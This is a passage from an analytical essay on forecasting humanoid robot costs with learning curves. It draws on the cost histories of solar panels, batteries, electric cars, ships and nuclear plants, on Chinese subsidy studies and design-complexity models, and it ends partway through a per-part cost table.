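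The rest of the car has probably become cheaper too. Manufacturers built few electric drive motors in 2010 and build millions now, and they have had years to simplify their designs. It is hard to tell from car prices how much cheaper the rest of the car has become, because prices also reflect subsidies, changes in equipment and the overcapacity that Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe in China. But electric cars share bodies, seats, windows, brakes and tyres with petrol cars. The industry has already made so many of these parts that cumulative production takes decades to double, so even a good learning rate would lower their cost only slightly each year.

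As with wind farms, the cost of the whole then falls more and more slowly. Suppose battery cost falls 20% with each doubling of electric-car production and the rest of the cost stays constant. In 2010 the battery is about four fifths of the example car's cost, so the next doubling cuts the total by about 16%. By 2026 it is about a quarter, so a doubling cuts the total by only 5%. A learning curve fitted to whole-car costs in the early years would have greatly overestimated later cost declines.

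Falling battery prices cannot lower the cost of a humanoid as much as they lowered the cost of an electric car, because a humanoid's battery is small. A typical one holds roughly 2 kWh, which would cost about $210 at the average price for car packs. Robot makers buy in small numbers and probably pay more, as makers of low-volume vehicles do. Packs for electric buses and commercial vehicles cost $207 per kilowatt-hour outside China, twice the average for cars, but even at that price the robot's battery would cost only about $400.

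If humanoids are to follow electric cars, some expensive part other than the battery has to become cheaper, as the battery did for cars. Actuators are the obvious candidate. Few factories have yet made humanoid actuators in large numbers, as was the case for car batteries in 2010, so cumulative production can double many times in a few years. But actuators may not improve in the same way. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that chemistry and materials science brought about roughly half of the total decline in battery costs, and they suggest that new electrode materials could often go into existing cell designs without changes to everything else. It is not clear that comparable discoveries remain to be made for motors and gearboxes.

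### What a robot forecast can borrow

Solar and battery learning rates measure the cost of a service, a watt of capacity or a kilowatt-hour of storage, while forecasts for humanoids usually concern the cost of a whole robot. The cost per watt or kilowatt-hour fell much more than the cost per panel or cell, because panels and cells became better as well as cheaper.

Measuring the cost of solar panels per square metre instead of per watt removes the gain from efficiency. In 1980, a square metre of panel was 8% efficient, produced 80 watts in full sun and cost about $2,330. In 2012, it was 15.2% efficient, produced 152 watts and cost about $164. The cost fell 27-fold per watt but 14-fold per square metre. If the learning rate per watt was 20%, the rate per square metre was about 16%.

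The effect is stronger for batteries. Based on Ziegler and colleagues' figures, an 18650 cell stored about 5.3 watt-hours in the late 1990s and cost $4.26 to make. In the early 2010s, a cell of the same size stored 10.9 watt-hours and cost $2.29. The cost per kilowatt-hour fell 74%, while the cost per cell fell only 46%. A learning rate of 24% per kilowatt-hour therefore corresponds to roughly 12% per cell.

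Todd's calculation starts at $100,000 and assumes ten doublings of production. With a learning rate of 16%, it gives a robot that costs about $17,000, and with 12%, about $28,000, compared with Todd's $10,700 before rounding. This conversion is rough and may be too pessimistic. Battery researchers aimed for denser cells because customers wanted them, and they might otherwise have worked on making plain cells cheaper. Robots can also provide more service per machine if better software lets them work faster or do more tasks. But those gains belong in a forecast of cost per hour of useful work, and including them in the robot's price too would count them twice.

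The histories are also somewhat encouraging, because other industries had already paid for much of the development in all three cases. Solar manufacturers got silicon and the techniques for cutting it from chip makers, and Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23% of the decline in module cost came from outside the solar industry. Portable electronics provided a market for lithium-ion batteries before electric cars used them. Humanoid makers likewise use parts from the electric-car industry.

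In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), the solar-cell researcher Martin Green argues that Kavlak and colleagues' method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The formula for module cost would have been the same if nobody had built the large factories, so a forecaster in 1980 could not have used it to predict whether they would be built.

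Much of the fall in the cost of electric cars came from cheaper batteries, so the three products are not independent successes, and the car adds less evidence about assembled machines than it seems to. Automated factories make solar modules and battery cells in enormous numbers of nearly identical layers, and both products improved mainly through better materials and larger plants. The electric car without its battery most resembles a humanoid, but its cost history is the least clear.

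## What Chinese state support achieved, and what it offers humanoid makers

China supported solar panels, batteries and electric cars for years while their costs fell, but that does not prove the support caused the fall. Local officials may have backed industries that were about to grow anyway, and demand outside China was rising too. Economists who tried to isolate the effect of policy found much better results for solar panels and car batteries than for ships.

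### The tools

Buyer subsidies raise sales by lowering the price customers pay. From 2010 to 2022, China paid them to people who bought electric cars. Production subsidies lower the maker's costs through grants, tax breaks, cheap loans or cheap land. Local governments also buy shares in young firms, which gives the firms money they need not repay if they fail. In public purchasing, governments or state-owned firms buy the product. Local content rules reserve a benefit, such as a buyer subsidy, for products with domestic parts.

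Buyer subsidies and public purchasing raise cumulative production directly, while production subsidies and equity investment help firms build factories and sometimes do research. In a paper on China's electric cars, Xing, Liu and Zhang also list charging networks, technical standards and openness to foreign firms as forms of support. They argue that policy worked because carmakers also competed intensely.

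Much of the support comes from cities and provinces. Officials' promotions depend partly on local growth, so many places try to build the same industries at once. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023) describes solar as an export industry that local governments financed. The central government first intervened in 2009, and since then it has mostly dealt with the side effects of local decisions.

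### Solar subsidies, city by city

This local variety lets researchers compare cities. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1,718 solar firms in 358 Chinese city-regions, mostly from 2004 to 2020. It identifies 78 subsidy policies from the text of every solar regulation the researchers could find. Of these, 61 supported panel installation, 27 production and 12 innovation, and some supported more than one. By 2020, 43 cities had adopted at least one of the 78 policies.

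Cities that adopt subsidies may differ from cities that don't, so a simple comparison would mislead. For each group of adopting cities, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a weighted average of cities that never adopted a subsidy, choosing the weights so that the average followed the same path as the group before the policy began. They took the gap that opened afterwards as the policy's effect.

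Solar firms in subsidised cities filed about 64% more patents, or 8.4 more a year in the average city, and the effect lasted at least 13 years. Production subsidies alone raised patenting by roughly 140%, and combining them with innovation subsidies raised it by roughly 190%. Both also raised revenue, exports and the number of firms. Subsidies for installing panels had no statistically significant effect on any of these.

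Demand may still have been important. A city that pays residents to install panels can't ensure that they buy local ones, so factories elsewhere may get the orders. A comparison between cities also can't detect anything that affected all of them at once, such as the European subsidies that created much of the early demand for Chinese panels. The comparison shows what production subsidies did when there were already foreign buyers, but it gives little evidence about what they would do for a product with few buyers.

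To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which subsidised firms can take business from other cities and firms can learn from one another's inventions. In the model, the subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought $1.65 in benefits to Chinese citizens, not counting climate benefits. Innovation subsidies gave the best return, which fits the earlier finding that research caused more than half the fall in module costs.

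These national figures are less certain than the city comparisons. The policy texts do not reliably show how long each subsidy lasted, and the model estimates the size of the subsidies from their effects. No city subsidised innovation without also subsidising production, so the ranking that puts innovation first depends on the model's assumptions.

### Batteries and the approved list

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, measured learning from production more directly. They used electric car sales and prices in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, and records of which firm supplied each model's battery. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred those costs from car prices, estimating the profit margins of carmakers and battery makers to do so.

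Falling costs can be a cause of higher sales as well as a result, and subsidies helped to separate the two effects. Countries changed their subsidies at different times, which raised some suppliers' sales for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. From 2016 to 2019, China also restricted its subsidies to cars with batteries from an approved list of domestic suppliers, which suddenly increased orders for firms such as CATL and BYD.

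Each doubling of a battery supplier's own cumulative output cut its costs by 9.2%. According to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford brief on the study, this learning caused 42% of the fall in battery costs, and technical progress across the industry caused another 34%. The estimated learning rate is sensitive to modelling choices, and was 7.5% in the January 2025 draft.

The 42% estimated by Barwick and colleagues and the 2% that Ziegler and colleagues attributed to learning on the line measure different things. Ziegler and colleagues counted only small improvements during routine production, in cells from no later than the early 2010s. Barwick and colleagues covered later years and counted every saving that came as a supplier's own output grew, including savings from better equipment and cheaper sourcing of materials.

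The 9.2% figure is more useful for judging how far a government can cut costs by increasing volume. Over ten doublings, it would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $38,000, compared with $10,700 at Todd's 20%. The rest of the reduction would have to come from research and general technical progress, which subsidised orders might speed up only indirectly.

Subsidies and learning also reinforced each other. In the model, subsidies alone would have raised electric car sales by 28% and learning alone by 95%, but the two together raised them by 204%, through the loop between price and sales that Our World in Data describes. The loop depends on buyers who want the product and respond to its price, and drivers already knew what they would use a car for.

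The approved list helped Chinese suppliers, but Chinese buyers paid more for their cars, and other countries lost an estimated $7.64 billion because production moved from more efficient Japanese and South Korean firms. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the list would have harmed China overall if it had come five years later, when there was less left to learn.

### Ships

Shipbuilding shows that state support can make a country the largest producer without much learning. China named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its 2006–2010 plan, and its share of the world market rose from 14% in 2003 to 53% in 2009. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, estimated the cost of this support from the behaviour of shipyards, because governments rarely publish such figures.

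Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur used data from before 2006 to estimate how a yard's costs rose with its output, and therefore how many ships it would build at a given price. After 2006, Chinese yards built more than this estimate implied, as if each ship had become 13% to 20% cheaper to build, while the costs of Japanese and South Korean yards showed no sudden change. The researchers treated this gap as subsidy and used the same method to estimate subsidies for investment and for opening new yards. A technical advance could also produce such a gap, but they found it even in older yards and in simple ships whose technology had barely changed.

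They estimate that the support totaled $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, equal to nearly half of the industry's revenue. It more than doubled the number of new yards, from 64 to 143, but each dollar brought only 18 cents in extra profit over the yards' lifetimes. About 70% of the extra output came at the expense of other countries' yards. They found no evidence of industry-wide learning in bulk carriers and the other ship types that China expanded most.

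Ship prices still fell considerably, because there were too many yards. A forecaster who fitted a learning curve to those prices would have wrongly attributed the fall to production experience.

American shipbuilding is a clearer example of an industry that never reached competitive costs despite state support. Until the 1980s the US government paid 30% to 50% of the cost of ships, and a law still bars foreign vessels from carrying goods between US ports. US yards built ships extremely fast during the world wars, but they could not compete with European and Japanese builders once wartime orders ended. With its subsidies, China at least met its output targets, several years early.

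### Crowding and the campaign against price wars

The type of subsidy partly explains the poor return on China's support for shipbuilding. About 69% of the money helped new firms enter, through cheap coastal land and easy licensing. These entry subsidies attracted small, inefficient yards, and only about half of that money went to yards of above-average efficiency, compared with 82% of production subsidies.

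After the financial crisis left many shipyards idle, the government banned new ones in 2009 and later directed support to a list of selected firms. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur calculate that concentrating production and investment subsidies on the most productive firms would have returned 71 cents per dollar, compared with 37 cents for subsidising all firms. The actual list did less well because it favoured state-owned firms.

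Solar panels and electric cars later went through a similar cycle. Chinese officials call it "involution", which MERICS describes as self-defeating competition with low profits and excess production. In July 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, warned against it. Officials have since pressed solar firms, battery makers and carmakers to stop selling below cost and to cut surplus capacity. If they succeed, prices could rise while unit costs keep falling.

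### Support for humanoids

China's national and local governments both support the humanoid industry. The national plan for 2026–2030 names embodied AI as a priority, and the industry ministry has set up a committee to write standards for humanoids. MERICS describes a national venture capital fund and three regional ones, which are to invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, shared between humanoid makers and other emerging technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids.

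Public money also pays for data. Robots learn manual tasks from recordings that combine images, movement and touch, and such recordings are scarce. Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei have large training centres that coordinate this data for start-ups. These centres also buy humanoids, so they add to public demand as well as subsidising research. But each centre needs a limited number of robots, and better data would make humanoids more useful rather than cheaper to build.

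In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned that the humanoid industry could become a bubble. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or firms from other industries (Xinhua, *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported Li's concern that a flood of very similar robots would squeeze out real research. Goldman Sachs had recently warned of overcapacity because firms were expanding production without actual orders (AFP, *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk*, 2025).

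MLex's *China outlines plan to advance development of embodied-intelligence industry* (2025) lists faster work on standards, rules for entering and leaving the market, and more research on core technologies among the agency's plans. The agency did not propose to withdraw support.

In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned firms ordered local governments and those firms to put humanoids to work. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports a target of 10,000 robots and more than 100 high-value uses by the end of the year. In August the planning agency again warned against a "blind rush" and promised a system for collecting data from real machines, according to *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (Global Times, 2026).

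The warnings have not slowed production. In *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026), an industry ministry official puts the number of Chinese humanoid models at over 400. Output of 100,000 units in 2026 would be about eight times MERICS's figure for 2025.

The large number of makers matters for costs because the 9.2% estimate for batteries refers to a supplier's own output. A firm that makes a million robots doubles its cumulative output 6.6 more times than a firm that makes 10,000. At 9.2% per doubling, each of 100 firms making 10,000 robots would have unit costs about 90% higher than a single firm making a million, although the industry's cumulative production would be the same.

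### A guaranteed buyer for a standard product

Most of the tools that China used for solar panels, batteries and electric cars have some counterpart for humanoids:

| Tool | Solar panels, batteries and electric cars | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer subsidies | National payments to electric car buyers; 61 city policies for solar installation | Discounts in some places |
| Production subsidies | Tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land; 27 city policies for solar | Up to 30% of automation project costs in some places |
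| Government equity | City investments in solar firms | State venture funds, shared with other technologies |
| Public demand | Guaranteed prices for solar power, in China and abroad | Training centres; a target of 10,000 robots at work in 2026 |
| Local content rules | Approved list of battery suppliers, 2016–2019 | No known equivalent |
| Standards | Common measures, such as watts and kilowatt-hours | At least 100 standards proposed by 2028 |

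The largest difference is in demand. Germany from 2000, and later China, guaranteed solar panel owners a fixed price for each unit of electricity, usually for about 20 years. Investors could work out a panel's income before buying it, and banks could lend against that income. The guarantee applied to any maker's panel because every panel produced the same electricity.

Humanoids have nothing comparable. The June order covers about six months and perhaps a tenth of 2026 output, and a target for robots at work does not necessarily mean purchases. An industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so 10,000 would cost 3 to 5 billion yuan, or about $450 million to $750 million. By comparison, governments worldwide spent $43 billion on subsidies for electric car buyers in 2022 alone, according to Barwick, Kwon and colleagues.

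More money would not fully solve the problem, because governments lack a standard unit of humanoid work to pay for. An hour of work in a warehouse differs from an hour in a hospital, and one model may do in ten minutes what another can't do at all. The standards could eventually help. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft covers methods for testing what robots can do. With reliable tests, a government could pay for completed work regardless of which firm made the robot. Common sizes for joints and connectors might also let several makers order the same part.

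### Shared suppliers as a substitute

Electric cars may partly make up for the missing demand. According to MERICS, the humanoids of the Chinese carmaker GAC use batteries developed for cars, and the Iron robot from XPeng, another carmaker, navigates with sensors and software from self-driving. Car sales have already created the production volume for these shared parts, so no government has to guarantee demand for the robot itself. Chinese firms also make up 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid components.

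Shared suppliers could also ease the problem of crowding. If 100 robot makers buy actuators from one supplier, that supplier gains experience from all their robots, even though each maker's output is small.

But shared parts mainly lower the starting cost of humanoids, rather than making it fall faster afterwards. Car suppliers also do not make every part a humanoid needs. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Makers of such parts need robot orders to gain experience, so it again matters who will buy the robots.

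### Foreign restrictions

Solar exporters built their industry before the United States and the European Union raised tariffs on Chinese panels. Humanoid makers face restrictions much earlier. In September 2025 the US government began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, as White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* explains. Such investigations can lead to tariffs.

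In July 2026 the US communications regulator went further and banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots, citing cybersecurity and the risk of disrupted supply. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ban applies to "new versions". That may be nearly as strict as banning all models, because humanoid designs change so quickly that today's models will soon be out of date.

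An analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, told Chan that the ban protects American developers from price competition but will not materially slow China, which has a large home market and can export elsewhere. The learning curve supports this on costs. If the ban removed a quarter of the volume that Chinese makers would otherwise reach, they would lose about 0.4 doublings, which would raise their unit cost by 4% at a learning rate of 9.2%, or by 10% at a rate of 20%.

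The ban could do more harm if American firms and laboratories would have been among the few early buyers willing to pay today's prices. It will also make a single world price less meaningful, as tariffs have already done for batteries. American buyers may pay far more than Chinese ones, and American makers would gain experience from their own, smaller production.

China also depends on foreign suppliers. Most major Chinese robot firms use products from the American company Nvidia, including the small computers that process sensor data inside the robot. According to MERICS, US export controls have not focused on these chips so far, but that could change as the chips become more powerful. Losing access to them could make Chinese humanoids less capable and so reduce demand at any given price, even if the robots cost no more to build.

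## Why complex machines learn more slowly, and what a robot's parts suggest

Governments can pay for more robots, but the savings from each doubling of production depend largely on the machine. Solar modules became 20% to 24% cheaper with each doubling, while nuclear power plants became more expensive as the world built more of them. One explanation is design complexity, or how strongly a product's parts depend on one another. If this explanation is right, a humanoid should get cheaper more slowly than a solar panel, because all its parts have to move together.

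### How linked parts flatten the curve

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives this effect from a simple model of trial and error. A product has n parts, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one part forces changes in d − 1 others, as when a longer wind turbine blade needs a stronger tower. In each attempt, an engineer picks a part at random, tries new versions of it and of every part linked to it, and keeps them only if together they cost less than the old ones. Each new version's cost is a random number between 0 and 1.

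If a part with no links (d = 1) now costs 0.1, a new version has a one in ten chance of being cheaper. Once the cost has fallen to 0.05, the chance is one in twenty. The chance of an improvement falls in proportion to the cost, so each halving of the cost requires doubling the total number of attempts.

Three linked parts that cost 0.1 each cost 0.3 together. Three random numbers add up to less than 0.3 with probability 0.3³/6, or about once in 220 attempts. When the parts cost half as much, the probability is one eighth of that, or about once in 1,800 attempts. Each halving of the cost therefore takes eight times as many attempts, or three doublings, so the cost falls by about 21% each time the number of attempts doubles.

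The general result is

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where c is the product's cost and t is the number of attempts. The constant γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 in the examples above. If attempts grow in step with cumulative production, this is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd).

| Parts that change together (d), with γ = 1 | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
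| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

The exponent does not depend on the number of parts, so the cost of a robot with hundreds of parts need not fall slowly if each part can be changed without changing the others. But more parts lengthen the early period in which the cost barely falls, before the curve reaches its long-run slope.

In real products some parts have more links to other parts than others do. A part can improve whenever engineers change any group that contains it, so how fast it improves depends on the size of the smallest such group. In the long run the slowest part determines how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which one part could change only together with three others, while the rest could change in pairs or alone. The slow part came to dominate the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.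 In another design four parts tied for slowest, and the cost fell smoothly. A few years of humanoid prices could come from a flat stretch or a sudden drop, and neither would reveal the long-run rate.

The model ignores the fact that engineers do not search at random and often redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another. The number of links also depends on how finely the product is divided, so a chart with boxes for "arm", "leg" and "battery" will give a different d from one that lists every bearing. McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing such charts with the cost histories of many technologies, but did not do so, and saw no easy way to measure γ separately. The theory gives a reason to expect a flatter learning curve for a machine with interlinked parts, but it does not provide a way to calculate a humanoid's learning rate.

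### Sorting technologies by complexity and customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, added a second characteristic, the need for customisation. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies into three levels of design complexity and three of customisation. Customisation matters because knowledge from one project may be useless in the next. A solar module is much the same in India and Switzerland, but the work of insulating old buildings varies from one building to another.

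In the interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt told David Roberts that a technology's complexity depends on whether replacing one component means changing many others, and whether engineers know how to change them. A phone, for example, can take a larger battery of the same voltage with no other change. By this test, a laptop is fairly simple despite its many components, while a wind turbine is not.

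| Group | Examples | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | 15–25% for mass-made modular products |
| Design-intensive, or adapted from a standard platform | Cars, wind turbines, rooftop solar systems | In between; about 10% is a common assumption for plant assembly and site work |
| Complex, or made to order | Nuclear plants, biomass plants, building insulation | Low; negative for nuclear plants worldwide |

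The figures in the table come from *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026), which cites Malhotra and Schmidt for the range of 15% to 25%. The 10% is Atouife and Jenkins's own working assumption for the parts of a project that are not mass-produced.

The typology is based on only 12 technologies, according to *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), a summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. Researchers already knew which of the 12 had become cheap, and this may have influenced which ones they judged complex. Malhotra and Schmidt call for more systematic and replicable measures.

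Schmidt also told Roberts about newer work suggesting that learning is fastest for simple products with complicated manufacturing. A solar module has few components but takes hundreds of production steps, each of which a factory can improve. A stone axe takes about five steps, so it would not get much cheaper even if robots made it. On this view, an intricate part that factories can make in a standard form is a good candidate for a steep learning curve, even if the machine around it is not.

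### Coal and nuclear power plants

American coal power shows that learning can stop after decades of progress. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced its cost from 1882 to 2006. Construction costs per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The share of the fuel's energy that plants turned into electricity rose more than tenfold in the first 80 years, then stayed at 32% to 34% for half a century, because further gains needed costly materials that could withstand higher temperatures and pressures.

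The price of coal went up and down with no long-term trend. Even if construction became much cheaper, electricity from coal could not cost less than the fuel. Humanoids have a smaller problem of the same kind, because their joint motors need strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and the cost of mining does not reliably fall with experience.

Nuclear plants did worse. Atouife and Jenkins report that the plants' costs rose over time worldwide, though South Korea brought its own costs down. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a blog post on the typology, attributes the modest costs in South Korea and France to standard designs. It adds that a plant can take ten years from first study to operation, so engineers may wait that long to see whether an idea worked. American safety rules kept changing in the meantime, which made lessons from one plant less useful for the next.

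### Cars, aircraft and industrial robots

The consulting firm Bain reports that electric car parts became 50% to 60% cheaper over the past decade and expects a similar trend for humanoids (Qian, 2025, *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*). But much of that fall came from the battery, and a humanoid's battery is small.

Aircraft resemble humanoids more closely in one respect, since extra weight in one part increases the load on the others. But the wartime learning rates of 14% to 16% for labour hours, mostly on aircraft, came from largely fixed designs, so manufacturers did not have to redesign linked parts during production. Humanoid makers are still changing their designs. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy study, cites an industry consensus that hardware designs will first settle around 2028–29.

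Industrial robots should be the best precedent because they use the same kinds of motors, reducers and controllers, but their price history is too patchy to establish the learning rate. Kodaira's *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (2024) dates their spread to 1980 and puts current shipments at about 500,000 a year. *The decline in industrial robot costs*, a page from Inbolt, a firm that sells to robot users, gives an average price of $46,000 in 2010 and $27,000 in 2017, a fall of 41%. If cumulative production roughly doubled in that time, the learning rate was also about 41%.

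ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* puts the rate at roughly 50%. The Boston Consulting Group expected the cost of materials to slow the fall in prices, but ARK, a fund manager that invests in technology companies, argued that 3D printing could cut the use of materials by up to 75%. In the newsletter *UC Berkeley Uses Artificial Intelligence and 3D Printing to Collapse the Cost*, ARK also inferred a fall of 20% a year by comparing a two-armed robot that sold for $25,000 in 2012 with one that Berkeley researchers thought they could build for $5,000. This compares a product's price with the estimated cost of a laboratory design.

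Figures for collaborative robots, the lighter arms that work beside people, support the opposite conclusion. ABI Research's *Collaborative Robot Average Selling Prices by Payload* (2024) shows the average price falling only 2.2% a year, from $33,871 to $27,714. If cumulative production grew 25% a year, the learning rate was below 7%.

The mix of robots may explain part of the gap between 7% and 50%. ABI Research notes that collaborative robots that lift more than 20 kg sell for over twice as much as those that lift less than 5 kg. If buyers switch to smaller models, the average price falls even if no robot gets cheaper. All these figures are also prices rather than costs, and Kodaira describes how demands for lower prices forced some robot makers out of business in the 1990s.

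### Where the humanoid belongs

There is a reasonable argument for grouping humanoids with solar modules. A factory can make thousands of identical bodies with no on-site construction, and software can adapt the same machine to different jobs. Humanoids are also small, which lets makers try out many versions. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) arranges low-carbon technologies by scale, from solar panels and e-bikes up to carbon capture plants, and a humanoid would be near the small end.

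Schmidt's test for complexity, however, suggests that a humanoid robot is complex, because changing one part means changing others. If an engineer fits a heavier hand, the elbow and shoulder need stronger actuators, which add weight of their own. The legs then need more power, so the battery has to grow or run down sooner. The control software also needs retuning because the robot's balance has changed, and it has to coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often a thousand or more times a second. McKinsey's April 2026 article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes an industry with no equivalent of an engine supplier, in which each leading project develops its own actuators.

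Humanoids and nuclear plants both have tightly linked parts, but the comparison is limited because a humanoid maker can build a new version in months, test it until it breaks and build another. The body needs little customisation, but a robot that has learned to load one machine may need new training and a different gripper for the next, and that cost recurs from site to site.

Humanoid robots therefore belong with cars among design-intensive products that factories make in a standard form. In the model, with γ = 1, four to six parts changing together would give a learning rate of 11% to 16%. That range rests on a guess about d rather than a measurement.

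Manufacturers can make a machine's parts less dependent on one another. Schmidt and Malhotra told Roberts that wind turbine makers moved from many local designs to standard platforms with small adaptations. Roland Berger sees robot makers moving towards actuator modules that combine the motor, gearbox, electronics and sensors in one unit. If those modules had standard sizes and connections, a supplier could improve the inside of a module without changing the rest of the robot. But setting standards too early can rule out better designs. Climateer notes that carmakers have saved money by building battery packs into the structure of the car, which an early standard for packs would have prevented. China's planned standards for humanoids carry the same risk.

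### Forecasting part by part

A forecaster can avoid choosing one learning rate for the whole robot by forecasting each part separately and adding up the results:

C = Σ cᵢ · (Xᵢ / xᵢ)^(−bᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the current cost of part i, xᵢ is the number of such parts that all industries have made so far, and Xᵢ is that number at the forecast date. The exponent bᵢ comes from the part's own learning rate. Choosing xᵢ is often hardest, because it depends on which past products count as the same part.

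Atouife and Jenkins show how much this choice matters for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Their core, the stack, comes in two main designs. Industry has long used the alkaline design to make chlorine, while the newer PEM design uses a thin membrane coated with platinum and iridium. The world had installed about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, of which only about 1 gigawatt was PEM. Atouife and Jenkins asked what it would take to cut the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt at a learning rate of 20%.

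If PEM's cost falls only with its own production, halving that cost takes about 9 gigawatts and $3 billion of purchases. If both designs share one learning curve, it takes about $60 billion. Both cases use the same learning rate and starting cost, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the starting count of cumulative production.

They assume a different learning rate, 10%, for pumps, tanks, engineering and construction, which make up most of an electrolyser's capital cost. Part of this experience may also stay in the country that gains it. By 2030, American projects would cost about $215 per kilowatt more if the experience stays local than if it spreads worldwide. The nearest equivalent for humanoids is the work of fitting robots into a particular factory, which a bill of materials does not include.

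Other researchers choose bᵢ for each part based on its characteristics. In *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023) interviewed experts about the complexity and customisation of each component in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They used the answers to assign learning rates, then simulated a range of outcomes. In their preliminary results, the novel components had the highest learning rates.

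The overall learning rate in a parts-based forecast can fall over time, as it did for wind farms and electric cars, because parts with low learning rates come to make up most of the cost. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) shows the same effect in electrolyser stacks.

### What a humanoid is made of

Most public bills of materials for humanoids come from consultancies that sell advice to robot makers, suppliers and investors. These consultancies have a commercial interest in a large future market, and they base their figures on interviews and models rather than published accounts.

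| | McKinsey | Bain | Roland Berger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts in the mid-2020s | $30,000–150,000 | $40,000–50,000 | Not given |
| Cost of parts in 2035 | Long-term target below $20,000 | $10,000–20,000 | $11,000 advanced, $3,900 entry-level |
| Largest item | Actuators, 40–60% | Roller screws and force sensors, about 40% | Actuators, 36% of the advanced robot |

McKinsey estimates that sensing takes another 10% to 20% of the bill, computers 10% to 15%, the structure 5% to 10% and the battery 5% to 10%. Roland Berger counts hands separately, at $1,400. Adding them to its $4,000 for actuators gives 49% of the bill, in line with McKinsey's estimate. Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators per robot and thinks critical systems such as actuators need to become 50% to 90% cheaper for commercial use.

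Planetary roller screws convert a motor's rotation into a straight push, which some humanoids use to bend a knee or an elbow. A threaded shaft runs through a nut, and several threaded rollers between them circle the shaft like planets around the sun. The load spreads over many lines of contact, so a small screw can carry a large force. The threads must match very precisely, which makes the screws slow and expensive to produce. McKinsey describes few suppliers, long lead times and few possible substitutes, because most machine tools use the more common ball screw.

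A six-axis force sensor measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. In a wrist it measures how hard the robot is pressing on something, and in an ankle it helps with balance. Manufacturers have to calibrate each sensor, and McKinsey reports that they have automated little of this work. Car and phone makers hardly use these sensors, so robot makers cannot benefit from those industries' large production volumes.

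Bain expects roller screws and force sensors to become 70% to 80% cheaper, and the whole bill of materials to fall by 60% to 70% by 2035. It forecasts sales of 6 million humanoids that year. If sales grow at a steady rate from about 16,000 in 2025, cumulative production will double a little over nine times. A two-thirds fall in cost over that many doublings implies a learning rate of only about 11%.

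Roland Berger's figure of $11,000 comes from an optimistic scenario with about 30 million robots a year. Starting from Bain's $45,000, it implies a learning rate of about 12%. Both firms have reason to be optimistic, yet their cost forecasts imply learning rates well below Todd's 20%.

### A worked example

Suppose a humanoid's parts cost $100,000, which is within McKinsey's range and allows a comparison with Todd's estimate. Makers had built roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. If cumulative production doubles ten times, to about 20 million, a single 20% learning curve lowers the cost of the parts to $10,700.

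The table below forecasts each part separately. The starting costs roughly follow McKinsey's shares and Bain's 40% for screws and force sensors. The past production figures and learning rates are illustrative assumptions. Past production includes all earlier output of the part, for any use, measured as the number of humanoids it could have supplied.

| Part | Cost at the start | Past production, in robots | Doublings | Learning rate | Cost at the end |
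|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller screws | $25,000 | 40,000 | 9.0 | 20% | $3,400 |
| Force sensors | $15,000 | 160,000 | 7.0 | 15% | $4,800 |
| Reducers | $13,000 | 1.5 million | 3.9 | 15% | $6,900 |
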